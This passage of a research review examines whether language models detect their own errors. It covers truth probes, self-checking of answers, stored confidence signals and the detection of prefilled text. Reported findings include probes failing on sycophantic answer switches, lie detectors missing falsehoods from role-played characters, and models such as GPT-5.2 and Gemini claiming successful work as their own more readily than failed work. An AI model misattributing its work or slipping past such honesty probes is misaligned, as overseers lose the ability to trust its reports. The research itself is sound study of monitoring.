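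An error from missing knowledge may be closer to this third category than to a false statement that contradicts something the model has learned. If a model guesses the birthplace of an obscure chemist, the guess may not contradict anything it has learned, but a probe that labels statements only as true or false would still have to give it one of those labels. A detector for a model's own errors would probably need to detect both kinds of error, though nobody has shown that guesses about real people produce the same hidden states as statements about invented cities.

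### Testing a statement-trained probe on sampled answers

Bao and colleagues tested whether a probe trained on plain statements works on the model's own answers. They prompted Llama-3.1-8B with 20 example questions and answers, then asked it questions from the TriviaQA trivia dataset and sampled 20 answers to each. They kept the answers that the probe rated more likely true than false.

The probe accepted 80.26% of the answers, and 64.06% of those were right. These figures mean little without the accuracy before filtering, which was 55.29%. Together, the three percentages determine how every 10,000 answers would divide:

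| | Right answers | Wrong answers | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accepts | 5,141 | 2,885 | 8,026 |
| Probe flags | 388 | 1,586 | 1,974 |
| All | 5,529 | 4,471 | 10,000 |

The probe flagged 35% of the wrong answers and 7% of the right ones (d′ ≈ 1.1). About 80% of the answers it flagged were wrong. The truth signal therefore carried over to some extent, but the probe missed almost two thirds of the errors. This was partly because it was biased towards "true", accepting 80% of the answers when only 55% were right. A stricter threshold for accepting answers would have caught more errors but also flagged more right answers.

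Several features of the experiment make it hard to say what the probe detected. The figures combine answers to many questions, so part of the probe's advantage could come from detecting which questions are hard. Sampling at random also produces some errors to which the model assigns low probability, and these should be the easiest for a truth signal to catch. Greedy decoding would produce fewer of them. Bao and colleagues didn't separate errors on questions that the model usually gets right from errors that it makes every time, although 20 answers per question would have allowed this.

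They also don't compare the probe with a simple score based on the model's token probabilities, which often did as well as transferred probes in Orgad and colleagues' tests.

### Comparing supplied and generated answers

A more direct test keeps the benchmark the same and changes the source of the answers. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, report a small experiment of this kind with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They found the direction that separates the benchmark's true answers from its false ones, then applied it to 817 answers from the model itself, of which 447 were right and 370 wrong.

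On the supplied answers, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.943. On the model's own answers, the direction from the supplied answers had an AUROC of 0.477, which is no better than guessing. A second direction, computed from the model's own answers, had a cosine of −0.095 with the first, so the two were nearly at right angles, as in the two-number example.

The fall from 0.943 to 0.477 overstates the loss, because 0.943 comes from a full probe and 0.477 from a single direction. In the main experiments by Lee and colleagues, the single direction in the base version of the same Qwen model had an AUROC of 0.815 on the supplied TruthfulQA answers. A fairer comparison is between 0.815 and 0.477, and the drop is still to about chance.

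For comparison, when the team split the supplied TruthfulQA answers into two halves by topic, the directions from the two halves had an average cosine of about 0.85. Between different benchmarks, the average was only about 0.12. Replacing supplied answers with the model's own therefore changed the direction about as much as switching to a different benchmark did.

The result comes from one model and one benchmark, and Lee and colleagues don't report how well the direction from the model's own answers separates correct answers from wrong ones. If it separates them poorly, its angle to the other direction may be mostly noise, and the failure might only show that these errors are hard to detect with any direction. TruthfulQA could make this more likely, because models may represent as true some of the misconceptions they repeat.

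Ordinary cosines can also be misleading. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that these cosines explained 56% of the variation in how well probes carried over between datasets, while a version that gives more weight to dimensions along which the data vary explained 98%. The AUROC of 0.477 is therefore stronger evidence than the angle.

Supplied answers can also be easy to classify for reasons unrelated to truth. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) tested 22 detection methods on six datasets. In four of these, the prompt contained a right and a wrong answer from the dataset. On one of the four, HaluEval, a method that only compared the wording of the answers reached an AUROC of 0.98. The method had some advantage because it had access to the correct answer, but its score shows that the right and wrong answers were worded differently,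 and a probe could use such differences too. Hussain and Kantarcioglu estimate that supplying the answers raised AUROCs by up to 0.43.

The other two datasets, HaluBench and RAGTruth, contain freely generated answers that were labelled afterwards. On HaluBench, a probe of Azaria and Mitchell's type still reached 0.91. On RAGTruth, which tests whether an answer agrees with a source text, every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57. Hussain and Kantarcioglu present RAGTruth as an unsolved problem for such detectors, but *Grounding Probes* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.894 for a probe on the same dataset. The low scores may be partly due to a small sample, since Hussain and Kantarcioglu used only 500 RAGTruth examples, 80% of them for training.

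RAGTruth's freely generated answers come from several models, and the detectors were run on them afterwards, so the tested model didn't necessarily write the answers. These results show that some probes can detect errors that arose naturally, but not that a model responds differently to its own errors.

### Changing the author but not the kind of error

To isolate the effect of authorship, researchers need to change who wrote the text while keeping the kind of error similar. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) come close to this in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*. They asked five models for long, detailed answers, then had Claude search the web to check and label each name, date, citation or similar detail. They used these labels to train probes that score every token as the model writes it.

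The team trained a probe on each model's own answers and tested it on the other models' answers. The AUROCs were typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the AUROC on the model's own answers. They also trained two probes for a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, one on its own answers and one on answers from Llama-3.1-8B. The two performed within 0.02 of each other, so a probe for this model could learn from Llama's answers and work almost equally well on Mistral's own.

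In this study, the type of text mattered more than which model had written it. Probes trained on short trivia answers had AUROCs about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones, however much short-answer data they used. Probes trained on long answers lost less than 0.05 on short ones. The two sets of tests aren't perfectly comparable, because the tests across models used probes that also made small changes to the model's weights, while the tests of length left the weights unchanged.

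Claude's labels were imperfect. A human checker agreed with them on 84% of a sample of 50 details. In a separate test with deliberately inserted errors, Claude caught 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details. Such mislabelling could hide small differences between a model's own errors and another model's.

This seems to conflict with the result from Lee and colleagues, but the two experiments changed different things. Obeso and colleagues always used errors that a language model had made while answering, so their training and test errors had a similar origin. Lee and colleagues supplied false answers from a benchmark. The most likely explanation is that probes are much more sensitive to how an error arose than to which model made it. No study has varied both factors on the same questions, so this remains an inference.

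Other findings fit this explanation. The probes in *Grounding Probes* detect errors from the hidden states of a model that only reads the answer, and Tan and colleagues improved error detection by adding a second model's hidden states. Obeso and colleagues found that probes on larger models did better on text from every model, and all probes did better on text from smaller models. They suggest that a small model may lack the knowledge needed to check a larger model's text.

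These detectors seem to rely on the model's comprehension of the text. They work better when the model can judge the text well, and it makes little difference whether the model wrote it. The model could still have a separate signal for its own errors, but a probe that works equally well on other models' text is not evidence of one.

### Would a truth signal catch slips?

A truth signal may reflect a conflict between a sentence and what the model has learned. If so, it should respond when the model reads back a statement of its own that contradicts that knowledge, much as it would to the same statement in a user's message.

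The wrong answers that Bao and colleagues' probe flagged may include many slips, but nobody has checked which ones are. Ying and colleagues ran a more specific test on errors that a model makes to please a user. They recorded a model's answers to multiple-choice science questions, then asked the questions again with a biography in which the user claimed expertise and preferred a particular answer. They paired cases in which the model switched to the user's answer with cases in which it kept its original answer to the same question.

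The model's original answer could have been wrong, so this test concerns what the model seemed to believe, not what was correct. A switch resembles a slip in that the model abandons an answer it gives when nobody pushes it towards another, but it may be closer to a lie.

The probes trained on statements mostly failed on the switched answers. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, their AUROCs were about 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. The same probes had worked well across definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics, and on some tests in which models deceived someone in their own words. A probe trained on all the datasets, including the switched answers, did well on all of them. The hidden states therefore did distinguish the switched answers from the others, but along a direction that training on plain statements had not revealed.

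Part of the problem may come from training models to be assistants. In the base versions of two Llama models, probes trained on several types of truth had AUROCs of 0.74 on the switched answers. In the chat versions, the AUROCs fell to 0.62 for the larger model and 0.59 for the smaller one.

This is evidence against the prediction that a truth signal will flag any answer the model "knows" to be wrong, but it has two weaknesses. The claimed expert may have persuaded the model, so that its new answer no longer conflicted with its view. Many science questions also require calculation, and the work by Poulis and colleagues suggests that truth directions carry over poorly to such questions. The prediction remains untested for ordinary mistakes, such as naming the wrong capital when nobody has influenced the answer.

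### Would it miss false beliefs?

A perfect signal of what a model holds to be true would not flag the model's false beliefs as false, because the model holds them to be true. A trained probe may behave differently. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out that probes learn from human labels, which may differ from what the model has learned. A probe could therefore pick up other signs of error, such as whether a claim is of a kind that people often get wrong.

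Results on TruthfulQA suggest that signals that flag false statements also flag the model's own mistakes. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.94 for probes trained with labels, compared with 0.44 to 0.64 for methods that used only the model's output. The paper attributes the output methods' low scores to the model's high confidence in the misconceptions, which its output reflects. A method that looked for a truth direction without labels did worse than the labelled probes, at 0.54 to 0.85.

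These figures show that probes can detect some popular misconceptions, including ones that the model's output appears to endorse, but not that the model represents those misconceptions as false. A probe trained on labelled statements might respond to the style or topic of a popular myth, and it might then miss a false belief specific to the model. The self-consistent errors in the previous section raise the same difficulty.

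Testing the prediction properly would require a truth direction derived from plain facts and a set of errors that the model demonstrably believes. None of these studies combines the two.

### Are supplied falsehoods easier to detect?

A truth signal may seem more accurate on false statements given to a model than on the model's own errors because many of the given statements are implausible, and a probe can learn to respond partly to how unexpected a statement is.

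The mix of errors alone could produce a large gap. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.98 for implausible errors and 0.60 for plausible ones, whoever wrote them, with both compared against the same correct answers. If 90% of the errors in a test set are implausible, the overall AUROC is 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.60, or about 0.94. If only 10% are implausible, as might be true of a model's own errors, it falls to about 0.64.

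Some evidence supports the assumption behind this example. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) reports that a model rejected supplied wrong answers more often when they were less plausible. That experiment, described in the next section, measured the model's responses about the answers, not a truth direction. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* found that many probes missed false statements made by models playing characters who reject the facts, possibly because such a character is more likely to make the false statement than the true one. This reverses the usual link between probability and truth.

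But truth directions don't simply measure plausibility. Probes in larger models could still classify Marks and Tegmark's negated sentences, which were often true but improbable. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* compared falsehoods that people in an earlier era believed with falsehoods they would have rejected. The direction separating the two was nearly at right angles to the truth direction. This suggests that a model can represent how believable a statement is separately from whether it is true, although the paper warns that its truth probe may partly track likelihood or coherence.

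Plausibility therefore probably explains some of the gap between supplied falsehoods and a model's own errors, but nobody has measured how much. The experiment by Lee and colleagues can't tell us, because they don't report how much probability the model assigned to the supplied answers or to its own. If the supplied falsehoods had been as probable as the model's own errors and the direction had still failed on those errors, plausibility could not have caused the gap.

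## How can a model reject an answer it has just chosen?

A language model sometimes rejects its own answer to a question when asked to check it. This is puzzling if the model's confidence comes from the same probabilities used to select the answer.

Suppose a model considers two capitals for Australia and gives "Sydney" 60% and "Canberra" 40%. Greedy decoding picks "Sydney", with a confidence of 60%. On a harder question the figures might be 51% and 49%. The model would then be very unsure, but it would still rate its answer above the alternative, because otherwise it would have given the alternative. (Random sampling doesn't raise the same puzzle, because the original probabilities may favour a different answer from the one drawn.)

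To reject a greedy answer, the model needs information that didn't decide the choice.

### Confidence from a second evaluation

*Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* (Fleming and Daw, 2017) describes two ways confidence could arise. In a first-order system, the signal that makes the choice also sets the confidence. In a second-order system, a separate evaluation sets the confidence, using evidence that only partly overlaps with the evidence behind the choice.

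Suppose that one process chooses between the two cities and is right 80% of the time. A second process sees only that the first chose "Sydney", so it should start with odds of 4 to 1 in favour of Sydney. It then looks at evidence of its own, which is six times as likely if the answer is Canberra. If this evidence is independent of whatever misled the first process, the odds become:

$$\frac{P(\text{Canberra})}{P(\text{Sydney})} = \frac{1}{4} \times 6 = 1.5$$

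Confidence in "Sydney" is now 40%, and the system rates an answer it didn't give as more likely. This can't happen if the second process has only a copy of the first one's evidence, because that evidence supported Sydney. In simulations by Fleming and Daw, the system detected fewer of its errors as the two sets of evidence became more alike, and none when they were identical.

A simpler way for a system to detect errors is to keep all the evidence behind its choice and go on collecting more, which may eventually favour the other answer. Fleming and Daw call this a post-decisional model. It differs from a second-order system in that the choice itself provides no new evidence, because the system already has everything that led to it. The second process in the example did use the choice as evidence, which is where the odds of 4 to 1 came from.

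Evidence from people suggests that making a choice affects confidence. Fleming and Daw cite an experiment in which participants judged whether a word solved an anagram they had studied. Their confidence distinguished right from wrong judgements better when they reported it after deciding than before.

Fleming and Daw also point out that an observer would use the same second-order calculation to judge somebody else's choice. A model that works this way could therefore reject its own answers without a mechanism specific to its own errors.

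### Asking a model to check and correct its answers

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* tested these ideas on Google's Gemma 3 27B. The model first gave short answers to 7,227 TriviaQA questions by greedy decoding and rated its confidence in each on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". It was then given the question and its answer in a new prompt and had to reply Y or N to whether the answer was correct. Finally, it was shown its verdict and answered the question again.

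Gemma answered 75.5% of the questions correctly. When checking its answers, it accepted 98% of the right ones and 68% of the wrong ones (d′ = 1.67). These percentages imply that more than four in five of the answers it rejected were wrong. After rejecting a wrong answer, it nearly always gave a different one, and overall accuracy rose to 79.2%.

The researchers then looked only at wrong answers and asked what distinguished those the model rejected from those it accepted. They also tried to predict which of its changed answers would be right. The table gives the AUROC for each prediction.

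| Predictor | Will the model reject this wrong answer? | Will its changed answer be right? |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.481 | 0.518 |
| Stated confidence | 0.737 | 0.524 |
| Probe on the token just after the answer | 0.958 | 0.614 |

The confidence the model stated earlier predicted whether it would later reject a wrong answer, and a probe on its hidden states predicted this much better. The probabilities that produced the answer did not predict it. The probe used the hidden states at the line break after the answer, before the request to verify, so the model had largely settled its verdict before reading the request. The probe's exact score is less certain because the paper's analyses give different figures, one of which is 0.892.

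These results are hard to explain if confidence is just the probability of the answer. The paper concludes that models have a second-order system, but a post-decisional account would fit the results as well. The model does more computation after reading its answer, and this could be a continuation of the evaluation that produced the answer rather than a separate one. The two accounts differ on whether the choice itself counts as evidence, which the experiment didn't test.

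Greedy decoding also doesn't guarantee the most probable answer overall, because it picks one token at a time. If "New" has a probability of 40% and "Boston" 30%, it picks "New". But if "York" then has a probability of 50%, "New York" has a probability of only 20%, which is lower than Boston's. Gemma's answers were typically one to three tokens long, so this could explain some rejections, though probably not most.

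The evidence that the model can predict successful corrections is much weaker. The AUROC of 0.614 comes from 856 wrong answers that Gemma changed, and about a third of the new answers were right. A classifier given only the words and length of the question and answer reached 0.585 at predicting whether the second answer would be right, although the paper doesn't say whether it used the same 856 cases. The probe did better in other tests, reaching 0.679 for a smaller Qwen model on TriviaQA and 0.862 for Gemma on a task about whether one sentence follows from another.

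### Where the model stores its evaluation

An earlier study by some of the same researchers also pointed to the line break. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model stores an evaluation as soon as it has read the answer or works out its confidence only when someone requests a rating. They mostly used Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers.

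They first steered the model along a direction that separated high-confidence answers from low-confidence ones. Steering at the line break changed the confidence rating most in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the last token of the prompt, just before the model gave its rating, had the most effect in layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token before the answer had no effect, even though the hidden state there produces the answer's first token. The signal that chose the answer therefore doesn't seem to set the stated confidence directly.

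The line break might have held only a copy of the answer, without any evaluation of it. To check, Kumaran and colleagues took the line break's hidden state from a question where the model had low confidence and pasted it into one where it had high confidence. The model's stated confidence fell. The reverse swap raised it, and swaps between questions with similar confidence had much less effect. The pasted state always came from a different question, so mismatched content alone can't explain why confidence moved towards that of the source question.

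They also blocked attention between particular tokens. With a short prompt, preventing the last token from attending to the line break changed up to 21% of the ratings, compared with about 10% in a control test. Preventing it from attending to the question and answer had no more effect than the control. The model was apparently retrieving an evaluation it had already made. With a longer prompt, blocking attention to the line break had no special effect, possibly because the information could travel through the hundred or more tokens in between.

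The stored evaluation also contained information beyond the token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the hidden state at the line break explained 38%.

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* used similar methods to test whether this state affects the model's verdict on its answer. The researchers replaced the input vectors of the answer's tokens with averages, which left the model unable to tell what it had answered. On 1,000 questions, d′ fell from 1.17 to 0.09. They then restored the original hidden state at one token and one layer at a time:

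| Token restored | Best layer | d′ after restoring |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the answer | 15 | 1.23 |
| Line break after the answer | 30 | 0.89 |
| Token after the line break | None | About 0.09 |
| Last token of the prompt | 35 | 1.25 |

Restoring the line break alone recovered about three quarters of the model's ability to detect its errors. Restoring the next token made no difference, although a probe could also predict the verdict from that token.

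However, when the researchers replaced the state at the line break with an average and left the rest intact, d′ moved by only 0.06 at most. Doing the same to the last token of the answer reduced d′ to below zero in some layers. At layer 27, replacing the answer's last token gave a d′ of 0.82, and replacing both tokens gave 0.31. The line break therefore seems to hold a backup of an evaluation that is also available at the end of the answer. The signal at the line break is enough to support the verdict, but the verdict doesn't depend on it.

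These experiments had more specific effects than Yuan and colleagues' attempts to patch hidden states between mathematics solutions, which reduced accuracy and produced incoherent text. They therefore give better evidence that a model uses an internal evaluation of its answer. But they concern short factual answers, and don't show that the same approach would work for an error halfway through a long solution.

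### Does the signal track errors or willingness to stand by an answer?

The probe in the checking experiment predicted what the model would say about its answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Its score had a correlation of 0.91 with the strength of the model's verdict and 0.46 with correctness.

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, examined the difference between a model's commitment to an answer and the answer's correctness. Models answered questions and rated their confidence. Later, they chose whether to commit to each answer and show it to a fictitious user, or to abstain and say "I don't know". In Gemma 4 31B, a probe just after the answer predicted this choice with an AUROC of 0.94, but predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66. The directions for commitment and correctness were almost at right angles.

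The study also tested whether the signal reflects how hard the question is. A probe at the last token of the question, before there was an answer to evaluate, predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.68, so most of the signal appeared after the answer. The checking experiment had used the third token of the question as its control, which is too early to reveal much about difficulty.

Stated confidence showed the same pattern. Across eight models, it predicted abstention better than it predicted correctness, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC. This gap could arise even if confidence is only an estimate of correctness. Suppose a model roughly estimates the probability that its answer is right and abstains whenever the estimate is below 50%. The estimate will predict abstention perfectly, but it will predict correctness less well because it is only rough.

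Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. In eight tests on models that answered without writing out their reasoning, the remainder still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). If the remainder had been extra evidence about the truth, it should have predicted both. The argument assumes that token probabilities capture nearly all the information about correctness that stated confidence contains. That is plausible because token probabilities predicted correctness better than stated confidence did in these models.

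In Gemma 4, steering along a direction specific to stated confidence also changed how often the model abstained. Steering towards low confidence made the model abstain more often. Steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model rarely abstained anyway.

A model can therefore reject its own answer after a second evaluation even if that evaluation is no more accurate than the first. On TriviaQA, stated confidence and token probabilities predicted about equally well whether Gemma 3's answers were right, with AUROCs of 0.74 and 0.76. The second evaluation is useful because it sometimes disagrees with the first, but an overseer who relies on it to detect errors will miss every mistake that it accepts.

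### Are its own errors harder to reject than supplied ones?

In the checking experiment, the researchers copied the model's answer into a new prompt, after the words "Your answer:", instead of letting the model continue from what it had just written. The hidden states they studied therefore came from the model reading supplied text labelled as its own.

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* also tested wrong answers that the model had not produced. For 1,929 of the questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote a plausible wrong answer, a related but clearly wrong one and an unrelated one. Gemma checked all three and its own answer.

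| Wrong answer | How often Gemma accepted it | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Its own | 59% | 1.78 |
| Supplied, plausible | 31% | 2.57 |
| Supplied, related but clearly wrong | 11% | 3.07 |
| Supplied, unrelated | 2% | 5.08 |

Gemma was worst at rejecting its own errors. One caption in the paper describes the bias towards accepting answers as specific to those the model generated, but the main discussion attributes it to how hard the answers are to evaluate. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the groups differ in several ways.

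Gemma's own answers differ from the supplied ones partly in plausibility. Gemma assigned its own answers a high probability, and supplied answers are easier to reject the less plausible they are. GPT-4o and Gemma may also differ in which mistakes they rate as plausible. The researchers didn't report the probabilities Gemma assigned to the supplied answers, so even the plausible ones may have been much less probable than its own errors.

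The label may also have differed. The supplied answers came after the words "The candidate's answer", but it isn't clear from the paper whether Gemma's own answers in this comparison had that label or the original "Your answer".

A less obvious difference is whether Gemma could answer the questions. All four groups used the same questions, but Gemma's own errors came only from those it had got wrong. The supplied errors also covered questions it could answer, and a wrong answer is easier to reject when you know the right one.

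This could account for the whole gap between Gemma's own errors and the plausible supplied ones. Gemma rejected 41% of the former and 69% of the latter. Suppose that it had answered three quarters of these questions correctly, as in the full set, and that it rejected 78% of the plausible supplied answers to those questions. On the remaining quarter, suppose that it rejected only 41%, the same rate as for its own errors:

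$$0.75 \times 78\% + 0.25 \times 41\% \approx 69\%$$

The overall rate matches the observed one, even though the model in this example treats its own errors and supplied ones the same way whenever it hasn't learned the answer.

Knowledge can't explain everything, though. Gemma rejected 89% of the clearly wrong answers. Even if it rejected all of them on the questions it could answer, it must have rejected at least 56% on the questions it couldn't, compared with 41% of its own errors. Plausibility, the label or authorship must explain the remaining difference. A fairer test would use only questions the model got wrong, supply other answers it found equally probable, and keep the label the same.

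Much of the signal seems to be shared between the two kinds of error. A probe trained on Gemma's verdicts about its own answers also predicted its verdicts about the clearly wrong answers supplied to it, with an AUROC of 0.84. A probe trained on those supplied answers reached 0.985. We would expect this overlap if the model evaluates any answer it reads, whoever wrote it.

### Why a model can do a sum but fail to check it

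A second evaluation helps only if the model can use the relevant knowledge when making it. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) found a case where models often can't. They gave four small models, with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, short word problems with worked solutions and asked whether each solution was valid. Some solutions contained an inserted error, such as "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 16 apples." The models' average accuracy ranged from about 60% to 99%.

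Bertolazzi and colleagues then used a faster approximation of activation patching to find which connections in each model affected its verdict. The most important parts for catching the errors were a few attention heads, the units within a layer that move information between tokens. These heads checked whether the numbers in the solution matched. In the example, they could detect the error because 13 and 16 differ, without computing 5 + 8.

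Such a check misses a wrong result that the solution repeats. If the solution reads "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples", the two 16s match. Catching this error requires the actual sum, 13.

The models computed the sum mostly in their higher layers, but the check took place in lower and middle layers, before the result was fully available. Writing more text doesn't automatically solve this, because attention in a given layer can read only what the layers below it computed for earlier tokens. If a model computes a sum in layer 25 at one token, layer 12 can't use it at a later token. When Bertolazzi and colleagues copied information from higher layers into lower ones, the models became much better at detecting the errors.

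This test used inserted errors in single-digit addition, and larger models may check sums differently. Sun and colleagues also found that a model's later layers can contain the correct digit when the model is about to write a wrong one. Together, these findings suggest that a model could have the right result and still accept its own wrong one, because the check doesn't use the calculation's result. Nobody has shown that this happens with errors the model makes itself.

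Gemma's factual evaluation also seems to form in the middle layers. Facts may be available there in time for the check, whereas the result of a calculation may not be. This would help explain why a method that works on trivia might fail on mathematics, but the explanation needs testing in the same model.

### How similar is this to the error positivity?

Like the Pe, the signal after a model's answer follows the response, varies with confidence, and predicts whether an error will be reported. *Metacognition in human decision-making* argues that human confidence and error detection both rely on processing after the decision. Fleming and Daw cite an experiment by Boldt and Yeung in which brain signals associated with detecting errors also predicted how confident people were in their correct choices. In Gemma, the state at the line break similarly predicts both stated confidence and the verdict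 on the answer.

It is less clear that the model's signal reflects accumulated evidence, as the Pe seems to. Steinhauser and Yeung showed this for people by changing the penalties for reporting an error, but no one has run an equivalent experiment on Gemma's signal. In Kumaran's results, the signal looks more like a decision already made. The answers fell into two distinct groups along the direction that predicted whether Gemma 4 would commit or abstain. The smaller group held 15.7% of the answers, close to the actual abstention rate of 15.3%. But the direction came from a probe trained to separate those two outcomes, and that training favours a direction along which they form separate groups.

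The timing is also only loosely comparable. The Pe develops over several hundred milliseconds, while the model computes its state at the line break in one pass through its layers. Later tokens also carried information about the verdict. The researchers tested two of them, both in the checking instruction, but restoring them didn't help Gemma detect its errors, so there is no sign yet that evidence builds up from token to token.

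The model's signal also appears when the model reads a supplied answer, so it doesn't depend on the model having made the error. This doesn't rule out the comparison with the Pe, because people can show a similar late positive wave when they watch someone else make a mistake.

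## Does a model notice when its output is not what it was going to say?

Gemma's evaluation of its answers, like the Pe, comes after the response. The earlier wave, the ERN, may come from comparing the response a person made with the one they should have made. A language model could make a similar comparison, because it computes the probability of every candidate token before one appears. It could then detect that the text contains a token to which it had given a low probability.

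A model's prediction is what it would write, which isn't always right. Comparing the text with that prediction shows where the text differs from what the model expected, but a difference is an error only if the expected word was correct.

### Surprisal and temperature

The standard measure of how unexpected a token is, its surprisal, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it:

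$$s = -\log_2 p$$

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. Suppose a researcher inserts a wrong word that had a probability of 0.001. Its surprisal is about 10 bits. On another question, the model's own top answer is wrong and had a probability of 0.6, so its surprisal is only 0.7 bits. A correct answer with a probability of 0.6 would have the same surprisal, so surprisal can distinguish the inserted error from a confident correct answer, but not the model's own error.

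Surprisal can also be high for a correct word. If the model strongly favours "Sydney" as the capital of Australia and a researcher inserts "Canberra", the correct answer will have high surprisal.

Random sampling gives some of the model's own errors a high surprisal too. How many depends on the temperature, a setting that makes the random draw more or less adventurous. A temperature of T changes each probability as follows:

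$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Suppose the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 90%, "Sydney" 6% and "Melbourne" 4%. The last column shows the average surprisal of the word drawn, calculated from these original probabilities.

| Temperature | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | Average surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.4% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.18 bits |
| 1 | 90% | 6% | 4% | 0.57 bits |
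| 2 | 68% | 18% | 14% | 1.48 bits |

Temperature affects only how the model samples a token, so "Sydney" has a surprisal of about 4 bits at every temperature, but the model writes it more often at higher temperatures. If researchers collect a model's own errors at a high temperature, more of those errors will resemble inserted ones, and a detector that relies on surprise will look better than it would on errors from greedy decoding.

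Models respond to how surprising their recent text is. G. and Lindsey had the base version of Llama-3.1-70B continue passages of web text. At a temperature of 1, its uncertainty about the next token stayed roughly constant. At lower temperatures the uncertainty fell as unsurprising tokens built up, and at a high temperature it rose. Steering the model's internal representation of surprise upward likewise made its next prediction less certain. The model therefore uses this representation, at least to set how confident its next prediction is.

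### An odd word in the model's answer

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) tested whether Anthropic's Claude models could recognise a word they hadn't chosen. Lindsey gave a model a short sentence, such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall", and asked for the word the sentence brought to mind. Lindsey filled in a random word, such as "bread", as the model's answer, then asked whether the model had meant to say it or it was an accident. Models typically replied that it was an accident.

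To find out what this reply depended on, Lindsey made a vector for each inserted word. The vector for "bread" was the hidden state just before the model answered "Tell me about bread", minus the average hidden state for 100 other words. Lindsey then repeated the test while adding the vector to the hidden states over the sentence, before the inserted word. With the vector added, Claude Opus 4.1 more often accepted "bread" as intended, and sometimes invented a reason for having thought of it.

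The experiment used 50 pairs of sentences and words, and another Claude model judged whether each reply disowned the word. Injecting the matching concept reduced disowning more than injecting an unrelated one, so the effect wasn't just from disturbing the network. Injecting the matching concept after the inserted word, during the follow-up question, had no similar effect. Among the Claude models tested, Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest reductions, and many others showed smaller ones. Lindsey graphs the rates without giving exact figures.

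Lindsey interprets the result to mean that the model checks the word against a stored record of what it was about to say. But the model might instead reread the sentence and work out again what it would have said. The injection doesn't fully separate these explanations, because putting "bread" into the sentence's hidden states might also make "bread" seem a natural answer on rereading. Lindsey checked whether the model could still copy out the sentence, but a model could copy it correctly and still associate it with bread. The experiment does show that the model's verdict depends on hidden states from before the word appeared.

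### Does the model check its intention or the question?

G. and Lindsey ran a related test on the chat version of Llama-3.1-70B. They found that when a prompt leaves the topic open, as in "Think of a food", the model has often settled on a topic before writing its first token. They began its answer with "Haggis is", let it continue, and then asked it whether someone else had written the beginning. On the five subjects they focused on, where short insertions reliably triggered detection, the model gave the verdict "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99.

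They then replaced the information the model had stored while reading the prompt with information from a different prompt, "Describe haggis". The probability of "prefilled" fell below 0.01 for four subjects and to 0.16 for the fifth. In all eight subjects tested, the reverse swap made the model disown answers it had written freely. The swap worked even when they made it after the answer was complete, which suggests the model makes the comparison only when it is about to report.

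This comparison didn't use the surprise representation. When G. and Lindsey applied only the part of the change along the directions for surprise and uncertainty, the verdict stayed the same. Applying the rest of the change reproduced the full effect. So a model can have a running signal of surprise and a separate process for answering questions about who wrote its text.

It's less clear that this process uses an intention. The swap replaced the stored request along with any plan, so the model may have been checking whether the answer fitted the question. An essay on pizza would fail that check if the request were "Describe haggis", while one on haggis would pass. Such a check can't explain why the model flagged haggis in the first place, since haggis is a reasonable answer to "Think of a food". Some expectation about which food it would choose must have contributed, whether stored or worked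 out again.

### How often do models notice?

Models often miss insertions that are more plausible than a random word. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models about harmless preferences, such as whether they would choose independent or big-budget video games. They kept only the questions that a model answered the same way across seven wordings, then inserted text arguing for the opposite choice into the model's output. When asked whether any of its text came from elsewhere, Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9% to 35% of these insertions, depending on where they appeared, and never flagged unaltered text. With the most effective prompting, it detected 95% of insertions in its reasoning.

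Opus 4.5 also often returned to its usual preference without reporting an insertion. Across models, detecting an insertion and resisting it were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.08), and they depended on different cues. When another model reworded the inserted reasoning, Claude models flagged it much more often but were not consistently more likely to resist it. Resistance depended more on whether the text opposed the model's preference.

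Wang and colleagues also found that, on software tasks, GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini were more likely to claim work as their own when it was successful. A model that denies writing a failed attempt may therefore be responding to the failure rather than to signs that someone else wrote it.

In a test on ordinary conversations, Claude Opus 4.6 distinguished original replies from replacements with an AUROC of 0.80, the highest of 14 models. But when the prompt only told models to continue the conversation, they almost never mentioned the replacement, and only Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever did.

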